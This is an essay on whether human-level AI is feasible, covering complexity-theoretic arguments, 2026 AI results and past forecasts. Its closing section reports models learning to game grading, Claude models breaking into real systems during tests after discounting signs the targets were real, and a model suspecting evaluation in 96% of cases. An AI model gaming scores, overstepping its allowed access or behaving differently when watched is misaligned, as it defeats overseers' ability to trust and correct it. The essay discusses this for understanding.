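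van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is infeasible. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program of limited length that chooses human behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They show that if she could always do this, she could also solve a problem that computer scientists know to be very hard. In that problem, someone has to decide from examples whether a short program can predict the answers perfectly or no short program can do better than guessing. They conclude that human-level AI is possible in principle but not in practice, and that the performance of current systems cannot scale up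 to it.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof, which assumes that the data could follow almost any pattern, including unlearnable ones such as the output of a secure cipher. Human behaviour is much more regular. If we replace "human behaviour" with "labels for ImageNet pictures", the same proof would show that no network could learn to classify those pictures, which networks have done since 2012. It would also show that a program cannot learn even to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

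Guerzhoy seems to be right. The proof shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the things that cannot be learned. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that something can be possible in principle but hopeless in practice, and the evolutionary arguments do not adequately account for that difference.

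Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, still hold that AI as general as human intelligence is mathematically impossible, because people and their surroundings form systems that never settle into a fixed pattern. They illustrate part of the problem with a bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, but a player who wins once and loses once turns £100 into £90, and almost everyone who keeps playing is eventually ruined. An average over many cases can therefore mislead us about how a single case unfolds. They argue that past data likewise cannot prepare a machine for human life.

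The trouble with this argument is that people also have only past experience to learn from, and they cope. If they can cope without a complete model of the world, it is unclear why a machine would need one. A machine also does not have to reproduce a brain to match what a brain can do, just as an aeroplane does not have to reproduce a bird to fly.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument about benchmarks is better supported. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a popular test of programming skill. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some problems were graded in a way that rejected correct answers, which understates models' ability, but several models could also reproduce answers from memory, which overstates it. On a newer test that used unpublished code, leading models at first scored about 23%, compared with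 over 70% on the old one, although the new tasks were also harder.

### How things stand in December 2026

An AI that solves an open mathematical problem cannot have memorised the answer, because nobody had one. AI systems have solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) explains that the model constructed spaces that match an ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. A computer has checked the main proof.

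For once we also have a rough count of the failures. In October OpenAI released papers by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which is extraordinary for unsolved problems, but a reader who saw only the 372 might think it could solve any problem.

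AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. No earlier OpenAI model had managed it. Nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models some extra access.

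AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data from one of them, Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

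Progress is harder to see on tasks that are not well-specified, where no quick test exists. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Machines also struggle with unusual situations in the physical world. In November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure. However, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

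Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the standard used. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that general AI was already here, because language models could attempt almost any task that people put into words. Landgrebe and Smith say it will never arrive. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman are already discussing what should come after it, and in November 2026 they proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). If the standard is matching people across nearly all intellectual tasks, the best systems are well past it in parts of mathematics and programming, but there is less evidence about work that lasts for months and has no clear score.

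### What the forecasts said about route and date

If we count this as success, or close to it, then the forecasters' conclusion was true, but so was the alchemists'. A better test of an argument is whether people could learn anything from it about how or when AI would arrive. Chalmers lists several dated forecasts, and we can add his own and Moravec's. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec 1993) set out a timetable in stages.

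| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | A machine far more intelligent than people by 2000 |
| Moravec | 1976 | Human equivalence, perhaps in the 1980s |
| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 |
| Moravec | 1993 | Robots that reason like humans between 2030 and 2040 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A runaway increase in machine intelligence by 2021 |
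| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2030 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Probably not before 2040, but more likely than not before 2100 |

Good's forecast, Yudkowsky's forecast and Moravec's first forecast have failed, though Yudkowsky had withdrawn his long before its date. The others could still come true, though Chalmers may have been too cautious. The evolutionary argument doesn't help us choose between these forecasts. It was as true in 1965 as in 2010 that evolution had produced human intelligence, so that fact alone can't show when AI will arrive. Forecasters who named a date usually based it on something else, such as the growth of computing power.

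They were little better at predicting the order in which abilities would appear. Moravec's 1993 timetable followed the order of evolution, with reptile-like robots between 2000 and 2010, then robots that learned like mammals, then robots that modelled the world like primates, and finally robots that could reason. He expected robots to understand language properly only at the last stage, by simulating their surroundings. Instead, programs without bodies learned language from text, and programs were proving new theorems before robots could reliably do housework. Moravec did recognise that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving, and he expected reasoning programs to surpass people within about forty years.

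Moravec's dispute with McCarthy ended more evenly. Moravec was right that AI needed vastly more computing power, but McCarthy was right that power would not be enough with the ideas of 1976. McCarthy also called it a fallacy to favour neural networks because animals have them, since nature could not try every possible design. His objection was sound, but neural networks still turned out to be the right design.

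Drexler wrote in a 2006 letter for a new edition of his book that major advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". He was at least partly mistaken, because backpropagation was already widely known by then and neural networks lacked mainly data and faster chips. In a foreword to the same book, Marvin Minsky gave a reason to forgive such errors, which is that anyone who could foresee a future technology in detail could probably build it much sooner. This is a fair excuse for not knowing how AI would be achieved, but someone who doesn't know how will usually find it hard to predict when as well.

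The success of language models also supports the evolutionary argument less than it seems to. Natural selection started with no intelligence to copy, whereas language models learned from people's writing before developers trained them further by trial and error. Their success shows that people can build very capable machines once such text exists, but it is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to find from scratch.

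### High scores and intended behaviour

The forecast also leaves out what the resulting system will be like. Training and testing both select for measured ability, so a system can score well without doing what its makers intended, as EURISKO's cheating rule did.

In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, warned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*). He thinks there is a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years. Many researchers would estimate the risk as lower, but his point about scores does not depend on his estimate.

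Tests of hacking skill provide some evidence for that point. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems on four occasions during such tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. The models found signs that their surroundings were real, discounted them and carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide this. The models were very good at the hacking the tests measured, but the tests did not measure whether they would stop when they found signs that the systems were real.

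Developers can add tests of behaviour, but those are proxies too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that an early version of one Claude model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave at other times. A field can therefore build human-level AI, by any of the usual measures, before it knows how to build AI that reliably does what people want.
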